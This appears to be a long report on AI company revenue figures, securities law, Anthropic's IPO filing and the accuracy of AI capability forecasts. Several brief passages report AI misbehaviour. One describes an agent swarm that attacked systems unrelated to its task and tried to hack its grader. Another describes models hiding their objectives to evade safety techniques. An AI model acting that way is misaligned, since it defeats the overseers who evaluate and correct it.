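In *The Beginning Of History*, Zitron took the annualized figures published since the start of 2025, divided each by 12 to get a month's sales, and filled the gaps with estimates he considered low. The total was $6.66 billion, a third more than Rao's figure. (The parts he lists add up to about $6.05 billion, which is still well over $5 billion.) If lifetime revenue was $5 billion, a run rate of $14 billion meant that Anthropic had earned 23% of it in one month, which Zitron also found implausible. He argued that Rao would have said so if the total had been above $5.5 billion.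 Zitron concluded that Anthropic could not have earned the $4.5 billion that news outlets had reported for 2025. He wrote that he was not accusing the company of lying, but he called annualized revenue "a deliberate attempt to obfuscate".

Another blog post, flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed*, took the argument further. It compared a run rate to a speedometer and lifetime revenue to an odometer, and estimated that Anthropic's run rates overstated its sales by 25% to 35%.

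The $5 billion total in Rao's declaration was GAAP revenue from 2023 through December 2025, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters Breakingviews, according to a passage quoted in a forum thread started by latinodev. The total therefore left out more than two months before the date of the declaration, which were probably Anthropic's best two months up to then.

Later figures support this explanation. Anthropic reported revenue of about $4.59 billion for 2025 in its listing documents, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. That was twelve times the 2024 figure (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), which makes 2024 revenue about $380 million and the total for the two years about $4.97 billion. A few tens of millions from 2023 would bring the total to just over $5 billion. Zitron's numbers for 2025 were also close. His total of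 $3.64 billion appears to leave out his estimates for three gaps in that year. Adding them back gives $4.64 billion, about 1% more than Anthropic reported.

The run rates can be compared with Anthropic's revenue for the first two quarters of 2026, which Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Revenue multiplied by four | Run rates reported around that time |
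|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | About $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on February 12, $19 billion at the end of February, $30 billion by April 6 |
| Second | More than $11.5 billion | $46 billion | $30 billion by April 6, $47 billion in May, $65 billion by the end of July |

In each quarter the average pace falls between the run rates at the beginning and the end, as it should for a company growing this fast. For a closer check on the first quarter, one can draw straight lines between the published run rates and add up the sales they imply, which gives about $4.1 billion. Dating each run rate to the middle of the four weeks it describes, rather than to the day it became public, raises the total to about $4.9 billion. The actual figure lies between the two. Zitron returned to the subject in May, arguing in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* that first-quarter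 revenue was hard to reconcile with the run rates, but this calculation suggests that they agree fairly well.

Rao's wording was still poor. By March 9 Anthropic had probably earned nearly $8 billion in total, so the figure was almost $3 billion too low if readers took "to date" to mean the date of the declaration. The word "exceeding" kept the sentence literally true, and under *Bronston* a literally true statement is not perjury. Adding "through December 2025" would have prevented the dispute. Instead, the public got the explanation from an unnamed person.

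Willison also argued that the run rates could be trusted because Anthropic had published several of them itself, some in announcements of funding rounds, where a false figure would be securities fraud. Any exaggeration would also soon show up in its listing documents. His argument is weaker for figures that reached the press through unnamed people, such as the $65 billion run rate in July. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn* advised readers to treat that figure cautiously until audited accounts appeared, since it came from the company's fastest month and circulated shortly before a share sale. It also turned out to be plausible, since third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is a pace of about $68 billion a year.

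### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

On September 29, 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion, and other outlets repeated the figure. The *Financial Times* reported on October 8 that annualized revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September, citing documents shared with OpenAI's investors. OpenAI was then negotiating a private funding round that could value it at roughly $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* in Hürriyet Daily News.

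The origin of the higher figure is still unclear. Dina (2026) collected the conflicting accounts in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. The *Financial Times* attributed the figure to investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic, and a source told CNN that it had not come from OpenAI. But Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, made after Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Mills, whose outlet first published the figure, called it an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, but did not say whose attempt it was.

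If the gap came entirely from gross reporting, OpenAI's partners would have kept $20 billion out of $70 billion, or 29% of sales. The equivalent share for Anthropic is 6% to 10%. OpenAI's share could be higher than Anthropic's, but OpenAI had lost the most obvious source of such sales. According to Dina, it stopped receiving revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models to Azure customers around April, when the two companies changed their agreement.

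The Information's account fits the numbers better. Reports in August had put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion, and adding 70% to $40 billion gives $68 billion, the figure CNBC published. If the investor did this, it was a mistake, because the $40 billion dated from mid-August and already included about half of the quarter's growth. If the run rate rose 70% to reach $50 billion, it started from about $29 billion at the end of June. Nobody has published the investor's calculation, so the match may be a coincidence.

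The day after the *Financial Times* story, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had told investors it expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Someone may have mistaken that forecast for a current figure. Reaching $70 billion from about $50 billion at the end of September would take 40% growth in three months.

OpenAI did not correct the $70 billion figure in the nine days between the two reports, and The Information said the company had not disputed it. OpenAI did give investors the lower figure. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a source who said company officials had presented it themselves. People considering the funding round could therefore learn the right number before they invested, while people buying shares in OpenAI's suppliers had to rely on press reports.

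Other technology stocks fell on October 8 along with CoreWeave, Oracle and Nvidia. Wheatley reported that Intel lost 5.3%, Super Micro almost 5%, and AMD and Broadcom about 4% each. The Nasdaq index fell 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August, and the S&P 500 fell 0.5%. Both indexes had opened lower before the report appeared, so it did not cause all of the decline. But the falls accelerated afterward, and several of the worst-hit companies sell to OpenAI.

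### When a company must correct a figure

A company generally has no duty under Rule 10b-5 to correct a false figure that someone else spread. The leading case is *State Teachers Retirement Board v. Fluor* (1981). Fluor, an engineering company, had won a large contract but had agreed not to announce it yet. Its share price rose on rumors, and investors who sold before the announcement sued. A federal appeals court in New York held that a company need not correct or verify market rumors unless they can be attributed to the company.

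Courts can attribute a rumor to a company that started it, and sometimes to one that endorsed it. In *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers* (1980), the same court said that a company could become so involved in analysts' forecasts that it had a duty to correct them. Liggett had commented on draft reports, but the court found that it had not gone that far. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago explained that a company also has a duty to correct its own statement about the past or present if it believed the statement to be true but later discovers that it was wrong when made. Courts disagree about whether a company ever has to update a figure that was right at the time but has since gone out of date.

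OpenAI's position therefore depends on which account of the $70 billion is true. If an investor miscalculated, OpenAI could legally ignore the result. If OpenAI gave investors the figure itself, its position depends on how it described the number. An estimate clearly labeled as a comparison using Anthropic's method would not have misled them. Calling it simply "our annualized revenue" would have been at best a half-truth, and OpenAI would have needed to correct it before those investors bought shares. Even if it didn't, investors who had seen the $50 billion figure before they bought would struggle to prove that they relied on the higher one.

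Staying silent about a rumor is riskier for a listed company. New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq rules can require a company to clear up rumors that are moving its share price, although the exchange, rather than investors, enforces those rules. OpenAI was not listed, and the companies whose shares fell could hardly correct a rumor about OpenAI's revenue.

### Rules on non-standard measures

Under Regulation G, which the SEC adopted in 2003, a listed company that publishes a financial measure that departs from GAAP must also give the closest GAAP measure and show how to get from one to the other. In SEC filings, the GAAP figure must be at least as prominent.

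Regulation G may not cover an ordinary run rate, because it exempts operating statistics, and many companies treat annualized revenue as one. The SEC partly filled this gap in 2020 with guidance that companies using such a metric in their filings should define it, explain how they calculate it and why it is useful, and disclose any important change in the method. Under that guidance, Anthropic itself would have disclosed its formula, which instead came from a leak to a columnist.

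The rules are stricter about gross and net figures. In 2022 the SEC's staff warned that a company may mislead investors if it presents revenue gross when GAAP requires net, or the reverse. If OpenAI had been listed and GAAP required it to report partner sales net, publishing a $70 billion figure that counted those sales gross could have broken Regulation G, even with a label explaining the comparison. Investors reasonably need such a figure to compare the two companies on the same basis, but they would probably have to calculate it themselves from the accounts.

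Regulation FD bars listed companies from giving material news to favored investors first, but makes an exception for investors who agree to keep it confidential. The rule would not have stopped an investor from making a bad estimate. But if OpenAI had been listed, it would have published its quarterly revenue, and reporters could have checked the estimate against that figure.

These rules don't cover private companies, but the ban on fraud does. In 2021 the SEC charged Manish Lachwani, the founder of HeadSpin, a private software testing company, with inflating its annual recurring revenue, a measure similar to run-rate revenue. The SEC alleged that he counted possible deals as guaranteed payments and faked invoices to support the numbers. He pleaded guilty to criminal fraud charges in 2023. Nothing comparable has come to light at OpenAI or Anthropic, where the disputes have been about the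 dates and methods behind the figures.

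## Anthropic's stock market listing

Outsiders relied on leaks and estimates of Anthropic's revenue until the company registered to sell shares to the public. It publicly filed its registration statement, the S-1, on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the offering raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering on record. While the listing was pending, chief executive Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. Anthropic was therefore describing the dangers of AI to readers of his essays and to prospective investors at the same time. Amodei could write fairly freely in his essays, but the company was strictly liable for errors in the S-1.

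### What leaders may say at each stage

A company selling shares for the first time has to be careful about when it makes public statements, as well as whether they are accurate. Section 5 of the Securities Act bars it from offering shares to the public before it publicly files a registration statement, and from selling them before the SEC declares that statement effective. Congress wanted people to base their decisions on the prospectus, the part of the registration statement given to buyers, rather than on publicity. Lawyers call a breach of these rules gun-jumping, and they call the months when a company has to be careful about what it says publicly the quiet period.

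The SEC has long held that publicity before the filing can count as an illegal offer if it stirs up investors' interest, even if it never mentions shares. Even a truthful magazine interview can therefore cause a company legal trouble.

| Stage of Anthropic's listing | What its leaders could say |
|---|---|
| Confidential review by the SEC, June to October 25, 2026 | No offers to the general public. They could announce the planned offering in a brief notice, sound out large institutions in private and keep releasing ordinary business news |
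| Public S-1, from October 26 | They could promote the shares in meetings and presentations, but written offers had to follow the rules for prospectuses. No sales yet |
| Trading, from November 19 to mid-December | Sales allowed. Dealers must supply a prospectus for the first 25 days, and most companies stay cautious until then |
| From mid-December | The ordinary rules for listed companies |

The strictest limits applied to Anthropic all summer because a confidential draft does not count as a public filing. The SEC requires a company that starts with a confidential draft to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it begins presenting to investors. The public therefore had a little over three weeks to examine Anthropic's figures before trading began.

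Without exemptions, a company preparing to list would have to stop advertising for months. The SEC's Rule 169 lets a company that is not yet listed keep releasing the kind of factual information it has regularly given to customers and suppliers, such as product announcements. The rule does not cover forecasts. A listed company selling more shares has a wider exemption that includes them. Rule 163A protects statements made more than 30 days before the public filing, as long as they do not mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to keep them from circulating during those 30 days.

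Since 2019, Rule 163B has let any company discuss a possible offering privately with large institutions. An executive can give a fund manager a projection that would be risky to repeat in public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticized Anthropic for boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion while it prepared to list. Large investors could lawfully hear that figure in private, while everyone else learned of it from the press. The quiet-period rules bind only the company and people acting for it, so the press can publish leaked plans. In September, Randall reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic was considering raising as much as $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and that Nvidia might invest up to $10 billion.

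Buyers can demand their money back for up to a year after a gun-jumping violation, without proving that anything was false. In practice the SEC usually makes the company delay its offering or add the remarks to its prospectus. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company went public. Google added the whole interview to its prospectus as an appendix, which made the company strictly liable for the interview's contents.

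Amodei published his essay on the slowdown on September 12, 44 days before the public filing, so Rule 163A may have protected it. Otherwise, it would have fit the exemptions poorly, because it contained forecasts about AI as well as facts. But the essay would have been an unusual way to promote shares, and there is no sign that the SEC objected. The SEC's letters to Anthropic about the filing can become public from mid-December and should show whether it raised the essay.

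### What the S-1 disclosed about compute

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing. At least $389.9 billion of this was with Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, and Anthropic had further deals with two smaller suppliers, Nscale and Lambda. Leases of computing chips brought the total to as much as $750 billion. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity.

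Anthropic has committed to spend far more on cloud computing than its customers have committed to pay it. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 14 times the figure a year earlier, but most of it came from usage-based sales, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue it had yet to earn. It had committed to spend about 44 times that amount on cloud computing.

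That ratio makes the position look worse than it is, since most customers who pay by use will presumably keep buying. A comparison with actual sales is fairer. The $475 billion equals almost 15 years of revenue at the first half's pace, or seven years at the third quarter's. Anthropic said in the S-1 that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. It also expected its growth rate to fall over time. To reduce the risk, it has been offering businesses lower prices for multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum payment, giving up some profit for more certainty.

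Anthropic has more financial flexibility than these totals suggest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. The cash on hand would cover more than a quarter of the cloud commitments, even without money from the offering. The SpaceX agreement can also be ended on 90 days' notice, and it makes up as much as $45 billion of the $389.9 billion if that total includes it at full value.

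| | What the public knew before October 26 | What the S-1 added |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the commitments | $517 billion agreed in 11 months, for 14.8 gigawatts, according to The Information | At least $475 billion for cloud computing, and up to about $750 billion with chip leases |
| Whether Anthropic has to pay | The terms of a few contracts, such as the one with SpaceX | It owes much of the total regardless of use |
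| Revenue | Run rates and preliminary quarterly figures | $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| How firmly customers are bound | Little | $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations |
| Cost of computing, first half of 2026 | Little | $2.4 billion to serve customers and $9.7 billion for research and development |

The leaked $517 billion figure was a good guide to the scale of Anthropic's commitments, but it didn't show how strictly they bound the company. In September, a reader could have believed that Anthropic would stretch out its spending if growth slowed, as Gerstner believed OpenAI would, but that was much harder to believe after October 26.

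Writers have given different totals for Anthropic's commitments, even with a registration statement to work from. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion, while Almazora's headline gave a compute bill of $518 billion. The writers probably differed in what they counted, such as leases, optional capacity or contracts signed after June. Anyone who doubts either total can look up the underlying contracts in the filing.

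Kahn reports that Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. The two costs in the table total $12.1 billion, which gives about $1.35 of revenue per dollar spent. Anthropic's ratio must therefore cover a different period or leave out some computing costs. Either choice could be legitimate, but investors need to know which one the company made.

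Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, which were missing from the October filing. Revenue rose about 143% from the first quarter to the second, but only about 45% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz thought the accusation unrealistic because the quarter had ended just 26 days earlier, and he expected the results in the next version. SEC rules bar a first offering on interim accounts that are 135 or more days old. The June accounts were older than that by November 19, so Anthropic had to add the September quarter before it could sell any shares.

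### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He thought this process, called recursive self-improvement, "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

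Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. That step was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The second was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third was for democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that limiting the pace did not mean halting the training of models.

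Critics had noticed the tension between Anthropic's warnings and its business plans before the essay. In June, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that within two weeks both companies had published warnings about the speed of AI development, released their most powerful models so far and filed confidentially to go public. Karpf accepted much of Amodei's diagnosis, including that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially if led by the company that was winning the race.

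Amodei's position was consistent, since someone can sincerely want all companies to slow down while refusing to slow down alone, and he had promised only the evaluators. The listing still gave readers a reason to discount what he wrote. A call for everyone to slow down does the leading company little harm if nobody acts on it, and it may improve the company's reputation for responsibility just as it is about to sell shares. The $475 billion of commitments also gave Anthropic a strong financial reason to keep growing. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

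### How the S-1 described the danger

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. Nolan counted about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300 pages (*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Anthropic warned that its systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure their alignment. Because the models write much of the company's code and do some of its safety research, misbehavior could spread into the training of later models. Anthropic doubted that even the whole insurance industry could cover the worst incidents.

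Few companies have written anything like this about their own product, but some readers thought it was too mild. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment as a routine problem, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The word "could" is consistent with that estimate, but also with a chance of one in a million.

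This resembles the Oracle bondholders' complaint about the word "may", but it would make a weaker lawsuit. Amodei's estimate is an opinion rather than a plan the company had already made, and it was widely known. Investors cannot recover under Section 11 for an omitted fact they already knew. Anthropic also described specific failures of its safety methods, which is more useful to an investor than a probability that nobody can check.

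The more serious inconsistency concerns recursive self-improvement. In September, Amodei doubted whether anyone should pursue it. According to Mowshowitz, the S-1 presented "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the core of the business plan, and Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. The two positions can be reconciled if Anthropic believes it must take part in a race that it wants to slow down. But someone who read only the essay would expect a company reluctant to pursue recursive self-improvement, not one determined to achieve it first, as the filing suggests. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic did not intend to slow down by itself, apart from admitting the evaluators, and the filing and the essay agree on this point.

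Anthropic wrote its IPO filing for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that it said little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. He is right that the filing said little about those risks, but securities law did not require Anthropic to say more. A long list of risks also helps protect the company legally. The statutory safe harbor for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, so a company in Anthropic's position relies on its written warnings to defend any forecasts it makes. Its lawyers therefore had strong reason to include too many risks and little reason to rank them.

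Some of the risk factors concerned what Anthropic and its leaders say in public. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company named Amodei's reputation as a risk to the business and warned that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic had already experienced this in February, when President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. A federal trial court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

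These warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain if one of Amodei's essays angers the government and the share price falls. They would not protect Anthropic if an essay contained a false statement of fact.

### The antitrust suit over the slowdown

Six days after Amodei published his essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Altman and Musk had both responded favorably to the essay.

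Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk violating it even if their motives are good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. If AI companies secretly agreed to delay their models, they could not easily defend themselves by proving the models were dangerous.

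It is hard for the subscribers to prove an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has to contain facts that suggest one, and parallel behavior is not enough. Several chief executives praised the same proposal on the same weekend, which shows that they hold similar opinions but not that any of them promised the others anything. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. He would have had less reason to ask for permission if he had already made a deal. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

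Competitors may jointly ask the government for regulation, even regulation that would reduce competition, under a rule that goes back to *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). That rule protects much of what the leaders said about new laws. But a public statement can be an invitation to collude. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had described on an earnings call the terms on which the company would stop competing on price with its only major rival. A chief executive who said "we will delay our next model if OpenAI delays too" would come much closer to that case than Amodei did in September.

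Antitrust law therefore pushes leaders toward commitments they can carry out alone, but Amodei argued that slowing down alone would achieve too little. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. No court appears to have ruled on the subscribers' claims.

### After the listing

On the first day of trading, Amodei went further than he had in his September essay. At the Nasdaq opening bell, he promised "unequivocally" that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems and take as long as it needed to be confident they were safe, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He told CNBC that the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but had chosen 90. Days earlier, the nonprofit evaluator METR had found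 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

Investors could hardly enforce the statement at the bell as a promise, because Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough and no outsider could show that it had taken too little time. Eleven days later, in a second essay on November 30, Amodei made a claim the public could check. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was to the model's training, though some headlines described a pause in its release.

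Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as his company's trial. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei also said Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

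The delay is better evidence of sincerity than the September essay because it costs Anthropic money. Six weeks of computing for research and development costs about $2.2 billion at the rate of the first half of 2026, though the true cost is probably lower because the company can use that capacity for other work. Mowshowitz's conclusion in October that Anthropic would not slow down by itself now looks too strong. But six weeks is much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped pacing would bring, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

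Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, despite the delay. The essay may not explain the whole rise, because rumors had spread over the weekend that the company had found a way to use AI against encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them.

Because Anthropic was now listed, how Amodei published the news also mattered. Under Regulation FD, the rule against telling favored investors first, a company can publish news on a website if investors know to look there. In 2013, after the head of Netflix had posted viewing figures on his Facebook page, the SEC said that an executive's personal page was unlikely to qualify unless the company had told investors in advance that it might post news there. Amodei announced the delay on his personal website. Anthropic faced little risk if it had named that site as a channel for news or issued the announcement through a recognized channel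 at the same time. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, and Amodei's essay was public, unlike the private tips the rule is meant to prevent.

In the best-known case of a chief executive's post causing trouble, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in 2018 that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The SEC sued him for fraud, and Musk and Tesla settled for $20 million each without admitting or denying the allegations. Tesla also had to review his posts about the company before he published them.

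Anthropic's first regular report will probably be its annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027. Amodei and the finance chief, Krishna Rao, will have to certify that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who willfully certifies a report knowing that it does not comply faces up to 20 years in prison. A newly listed company's first annual report does not have to include management's assessment of its financial controls or an auditor's opinion on them.

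The listing also gave Amodei some protection. The safe harbor for forecasts now covers Anthropic, so he can predict the company's revenue or describe its plans with less risk of a private lawsuit.

Shareholders have little power to remove him if they dislike what he says. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law requires such a company to report to its shareholders on that purpose at least every two years. Only shareholders who own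 at least 2% of a listed company's shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue to enforce this balance, so other people who think Anthropic has broken its safety promises cannot use this law.

By early December, no shareholder appeared to have sued over the listing, and Anthropic did not appear to have corrected its prospectus. *Fortune*'s *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put the shares about 45% above the offer price on December 4, so buyers in the offering would have had nothing to recover under Section 11 anyway.

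## Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability

Leaders of AI companies predict when AI will be able to do certain jobs, and two well-known dates they gave have passed. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within six months, and Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI might have an AI research assistant by September 2026.

### Amodei's forecast about code

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in "three to six months" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In twelve months, he added, AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to decide what to build and how the parts should fit together.

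Amodei did not say whose code he meant. When the six months ran out in September 2025, The Information described the forecast as covering "all code". That month Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, a range too wide to show whether the forecast had come true even there. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

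Both remarks appear in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research published about seven months after the forecast. Redwood estimated that AI was writing about half of the code Anthropic merged, meaning code added to a shared codebase for other employees or customers to use. It put the share at probably closer to 90% if all useful code counted, including scripts run only once. Redwood based these estimates partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

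Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. According to a footnote, leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also counted scripts and experimental code. The footnote describes the 80% figure as conservative because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work and doesn't credit Claude with code that other software generates automatically. The wider definition may also explain why Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026).

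In its October 2026 listing documents, Anthropic told investors that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) points out that the filing does not define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.

| Code counted | AI's share | Did AI reach 90% by September 2025? |
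|---|---|---|
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025, by Redwood's estimate | Possibly |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, by Redwood's estimate; more than 80% in May 2026 | No |
| "Contributions" at Anthropic | Over 90% in September 2026 | Unknown, because Anthropic gave no figure for 2025 |
| Merged code at more than 500 organizations | About 30% in early 2026 | No |
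| Code by 7,258 web developers | About 28% in 2025 and 56% in 2026 | No |

The last two rows come from DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* and Askayo (2026), in *The Hype Meets the Data*. Both surveys asked developers to estimate the share themselves, so the figures are rough, but they are too far below the forecast for measurement error to explain the gap. A survey by the software company JetBrains (2026) found that nearly a quarter of developers still wrote about three quarters of their code by hand.

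Amodei's forecast was therefore wrong for the software industry and probably wrong for Anthropic, unless he meant to include throwaway scripts. He was right about the direction, and his timing for Anthropic was off by months rather than years. Redwood thought the forecast, reasonably interpreted, would take nine to 15 months to come true at Anthropic. At 14 months, AI's share of merged code there was "more than 80%", so Redwood's range may also have been slightly too optimistic.

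The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster a company works, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI really wrote 90% of the code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain. The multiple in the listing documents was more than 45 for the third quarter. The two figures are hard to compare because the first describes a typical engineer and the second is an average, which a few very heavy users of AI could raise. Output may still have grown that quickly.

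### OpenAI's research intern

On a livestream in October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In a post on X the same day, he called these internal goals and warned that "we may totally fail". The Information reported from the livestream that OpenAI "expects" to meet both dates, and called this a very specific prediction by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Calling an outcome plausible or a goal is weaker than expecting it, so OpenAI could miss the dates without having been wrong, but people who heard an expectation would feel misled.

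OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had met the first goal, a research intern, "according to our measurements". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor in OpenAI's research organization, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices.

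Those figures measure how much researchers use the agents, not how well the agents perform. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to check whether agents had finished the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose from January to July. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This does not contradict the announcement, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. The results leave open how often agents succeed at work lasting several days, which is the hardest part of the definition. OpenAI did not specify a threshold for meeting its forecast, and it judged the outcome itself.

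On September 29, Altman told OpenAI's developer conference, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). He did not repeat the earlier qualification about OpenAI's own measurements.

The 2028 goal will be harder to judge. In 2025, Pachocki described the goal as a system that could autonomously deliver larger research projects. In the September 2026 announcement, OpenAI described a system that "can work under human supervision". A single system could fit both descriptions, but one that needed help every few hours would fit only the second. OpenAI could prevent an argument in March 2028 by publishing now the test for whether it has met the goal.

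### Legg's 65% and the Brier score

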